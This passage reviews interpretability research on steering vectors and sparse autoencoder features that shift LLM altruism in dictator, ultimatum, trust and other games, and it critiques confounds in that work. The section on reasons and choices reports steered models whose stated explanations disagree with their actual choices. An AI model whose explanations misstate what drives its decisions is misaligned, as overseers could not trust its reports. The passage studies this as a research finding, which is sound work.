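The simplest method contrasts two sets of prompts. A researcher has the model answer questions with instructions to be altruistic and again with instructions to be selfish, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation under altruistic instructions − average activation under selfish instructions

The researcher then gives the model a neutral prompt and adds a multiple of this steering vector at the same layer:

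steered activation = original activation + k × v

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, which averaged (3, 1) under the altruistic instructions and (1, 2) under the selfish ones. The vector would be (2, −1). An activation of (2, 2) would become (4, 1) with k = 1 and (0, 3) with k = −1.

Such a vector picks up every difference between the two sets of prompts, including irrelevant ones such as longer answers. A sparse autoencoder can help to separate them. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time:

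activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f values are zero for any given prompt. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely, and then steer with only the features they want.

### Features from the dictator game

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* applied sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.1 8B. The model divided $100 in a dictator game, under two prompts that differed in one word. It gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it a "selfish" one. It gave 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

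They repeated the contrast with eight variations in the sum, the adjectives or the phrasing, and kept only features that pointed in the same direction every time. They then selected the 2,048 of these that contributed most to the difference, or 0.024% of all the features in the model's 32 layers. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

To test whether these features affect the choice, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced the features' activations with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Average giving fell from 49.1% to 30.5%. Giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so the swap reproduced about 69% of the prompts' effect.

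They also sorted some of the features by whether quick judgements or multi-step reasoning questions activated them more. Swapping the 328 reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 points, and swapping the 327 quick-judgement features lowered it by only 1.0. Swapping both groups lowered it by 18.8, more than the two separate effects combined. The groups therefore don't act independently, and the small effect of swapping the quick-judgement features alone understates their role.

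The researchers combined these 655 features into a steering vector and applied it with neutral prompts. In the dictator game, positive steering concentrated the answers on an equal split, and negative steering moved them towards zero. They then applied the same vector in games they had not used to choose the features. In the trust game, positive steering raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and negative steering lowered it to 2.8%.

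In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both offers and minimum acceptable offers, and negative steering lowered both. The study plots these answers without giving averages, so the size of the effects is unclear. The researchers did not use the ultimatum game to select the features, but Llama's training data almost certainly included text about it.

### Generosity or larger numbers

Since a generous responder would accept any offer, a vector that adds generosity should raise offers but not minimum acceptable offers.

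| What positive steering adds | Offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Choice between accepting and rejecting a low offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Rises | Falls, or stays near zero | Accepts more often |
| Dislike of unequal payoffs | Rises towards half | Rises towards half | Rejects more often |
| A tendency to write larger numbers | Rises | Rises | No change |

The results count against pure generosity but fit either of the other two rows. The concentration on equal splits in the dictator game suggests a dislike of inequality. But some of the features are closely tied to particular numbers. One in layer 23 makes the words "split" and "50" more likely, and one in layer 28 does the same for "zero" and "0". These features might represent ideas about how to divide money, or just the number the model is about to write.

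The prompts used to find the features can't show whether the features reflect generosity or a tendency to state larger numbers. In all nine pairs, the model stated the amount for the other player, so a more generous answer was always a larger number. The same was true of every game used to test the vector except the responder's side of the ultimatum game.

The researchers tested whether steering affects numbers in general by applying it to three reasoning puzzles, and the model's answers barely changed. But the puzzles have definite answers (1, 5 and 7), and a bias towards larger numbers could be too weak to override a known answer while still affecting an open choice between 0 and 100.

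They also steered the model on two investment questions, in which it divides $100 between today and next year, or between a safe and a risky asset. The study relates these results to evidence that people's preferences in different areas are correlated. But no other player benefits from the investment, so if the vector raises the amount invested, a tendency towards larger numbers is at least as simple an explanation.

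Two changes to the ultimatum prompts would help. The proposer could state how much to keep, so that a more generous answer is a smaller number. The responder could accept or reject a given offer, so that the answer isn't a number.

### A vector from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built their altruism vector without using any games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5 7B answered each under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less, then averaged the differences in activations at layer 20 of 28.

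The vector was therefore not derived from any of the six test games, which makes this a wider test of transfer than starting from the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the model played only the proposer.

| Game | Effect of positive steering |
|---|---|
| Dictator game | Average gift rose from $15 out of $100 to as much as $55 |
| Ultimatum game | Offers rose |
| Apology game, where the model can compensate a player it cost $100 | Payments rose by about 50% at the highest strength |
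| Prisoner's dilemma | The model cooperated more often |
| Trust game | Altruism ratings rose |
| Overfishing game, where two players catch fish from a shared lake | Altruism ratings rose |

A tendency to write larger numbers can't explain all of these results, because the choice in the prisoner's dilemma is between two words, and the altruistic choice in the overfishing game is to take fewer fish. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain a gift of $55 either, since the giver ends up with less than the recipient. Generosity fits better, but Sun and Zhang did not test it on the responder, where it predicts different behaviour from a dislike of inequality. For the overfishing game, they also report ratings rather than catches, and the ratings may reflect the model's reasons more than the number of fish it took.

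Negative steering worked less well, making choices slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2. Beyond that, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single scale. Strong steering may also damage the answers, since at extreme strengths in either direction the model sometimes switched to Chinese or gave reasons that didn't match its choice.

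Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train small additions to a model's attention weights. The effect of these additions on the activations varies with the prompt, so the method does not assume that each trait has one fixed direction. The training material covers many instructions and concepts, and the tests include the dictator and ultimatum games. They report that, on most overall scores, the method matches or beats methods built for particular tasks.

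### When the reasons and the choices disagree

Steering changed how Sun and Zhang's model explained its choices. In the dictator game, as steering strength rose from −3 to +3, the word "utility" fell from 1.5 uses per answer to almost none, and "kind" rose from none to 1.1. The explanations sometimes changed much more than the choices. In the apology game, altruism ratings tripled between no steering and the highest strength, but payments rose by only half.

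Positive steering with a second vector, for forgiveness, raised forgiveness ratings in every scenario but made several of the choices less forgiving. In a trust game with a player who had previously kept everything, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent only around $30.

One of these scenarios resembles the responder's decision in the ultimatum game. The other player has taken $15 more than their share, and the model can pay $5 to make them lose $15. Someone who forgives the other player has no reason to pay. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving, even though its explanations became more forgiving. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) found a milder mismatch in negotiations between buyers and sellers, where steering changed how often models apologised or expressed gratitude but had no significant effect on agreement rates or prices.

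Sun and Zhang also built a vector for how altruistic the model expects other players to be. They rewrote the games so that the model predicted the other player's choice, and this vector moved the predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. If a model makes high offers in the ultimatum game because it expects low ones to be rejected, steering it to expect a more lenient responder should lower its offers. Sun and Zhang didn't test this, because they measured only the model's predictions when they steered its expectations.

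Emotions may also influence rejections. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) built vectors from people's descriptions of emotional events and tested them in seven kinds of game, including the ultimatum game. The vectors changed the models' choices, but often erratically and not in the way human emotions would.

It is also unclear whether the vectors produced the intended emotions. Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked Qwen2.5 models to name their emotional state. At a strength of 1, the angry vector made "anger" the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers, but the vectors for sadness, fear, disgust and surprise never produced the matching answer. The game experiments used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5, although they steered a third of the layers at once, which may have had a greater effect.

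### Prompting and steering the responder

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, September 2026) compared several ways of changing how Llama 3.3 70B responds to offers. The model received an offer out of 100 tokens and accepted or rejected it, so a tendency to write larger numbers couldn't directly affect the answer. Each condition had 40 simulated responders.

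One method trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's choice from its activations, and used the probe's weights as the steering vector. Another amplified a single autoencoder feature labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions".

| Method | Lowest offers the model usually accepted |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Just above 30 |
| Altruistic persona in the prompt | 10 |
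| Six worked examples in the prompt | From about 40 when all the examples rejected to about 10 when all accepted |
| Steering with the probe | From 30 to 60, depending on strength |

Fan and colleagues show the result for the autoencoder feature only as a curve and don't state a threshold. That feature is the better test of transfer because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary chat conversations. The probe was trained on the model's own decisions in the ultimatum game, so the game wasn't held out from its training.

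The worked examples moved the threshold about as much as the probe did. Fan and colleagues conclude that steering has less of an advantage over prompting here than in their gambling task, where examples couldn't make the model take more risks.

In one study, accepting an offer counts as altruistic, so more altruism means a lower minimum acceptable offer. The dictator-game study describes positive steering as making play more prosocial in every game, even though minimum acceptable offers rose with it. The two studies use similar words for opposite changes in the responder's behaviour, so a claim that steering made a responder "more altruistic" is ambiguous unless it is accompanied by whether the minimum acceptable offer rose or fell.

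It is also doubtful that the probe measures altruism. The accepted offers in its training data were mostly the larger ones, so the probe could predict many choices from the offer's size alone. Its 82% accuracy on new trials doesn't rule this out. When steering raised the acceptance threshold, the average probe score also rose, although a higher score was supposed to indicate greater willingness to accept.

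Fan and colleagues interpret the scores as confirming that the probe captures a real preference. But at the highest setting the model refuses an equal split, which a generous, selfish or inequality-averse player would accept. Training the probe on different responses to the same offer would remove the influence of offer size.

### What steering can show about training

Vectors would be easier to interpret if each represented a single motive. *IDEEA* (2026) uses the dictator game to steer models towards four aims: maximising one's own payoff, one's lead over the other player, the equality of the payoffs, or their total. These aims predict different responses in the ultimatum game. If the proposer offers 20 out of 100, a responder who wants the highest payoff or the highest total accepts, while one who wants the largest lead or equal payoffs refuses. An offer of 60 distinguishes the last two,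 because the responder who wants the largest lead accepts it and the one who wants equal payoffs still refuses.

Existing vectors built from one game, or from moral dilemmas, can change play in another game. This is good evidence that the model uses some shared features, because the vectors would be unlikely to have this effect if the model had learned a separate answer for each game. Behavioural tests are weaker evidence, since a model with separate answers could also be generous in both games. Contamination is still a problem, because a shared feature could represent what the model has read about how generous people play. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does not establish where its features came from.

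Steering also can't show what a model would learn from training. Adding a vector shows that a feature can change offers, but a model trained to share in the dictator game might rely on other features, or on the labels on the choices, as Lu and colleagues' agents may have done.

A researcher could test this by training one copy of a model on the dictator game and a control copy on neutral material, then comparing their activations when they play the ultimatum game. If the trained copy's activations have moved along the altruism vector, the researcher can subtract that movement and have the copy play again. If training raised the average offer by 9 points more than in the control, and the subtraction removed 7 of them, most of the transfer would depend on that vector. If it removed only 1, the transfer would have come mainly from something else. Neither Sun and Zhang, nor Fan and colleagues,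 nor the researchers who found the dictator-game features trained a model on one game to see whether these features changed.
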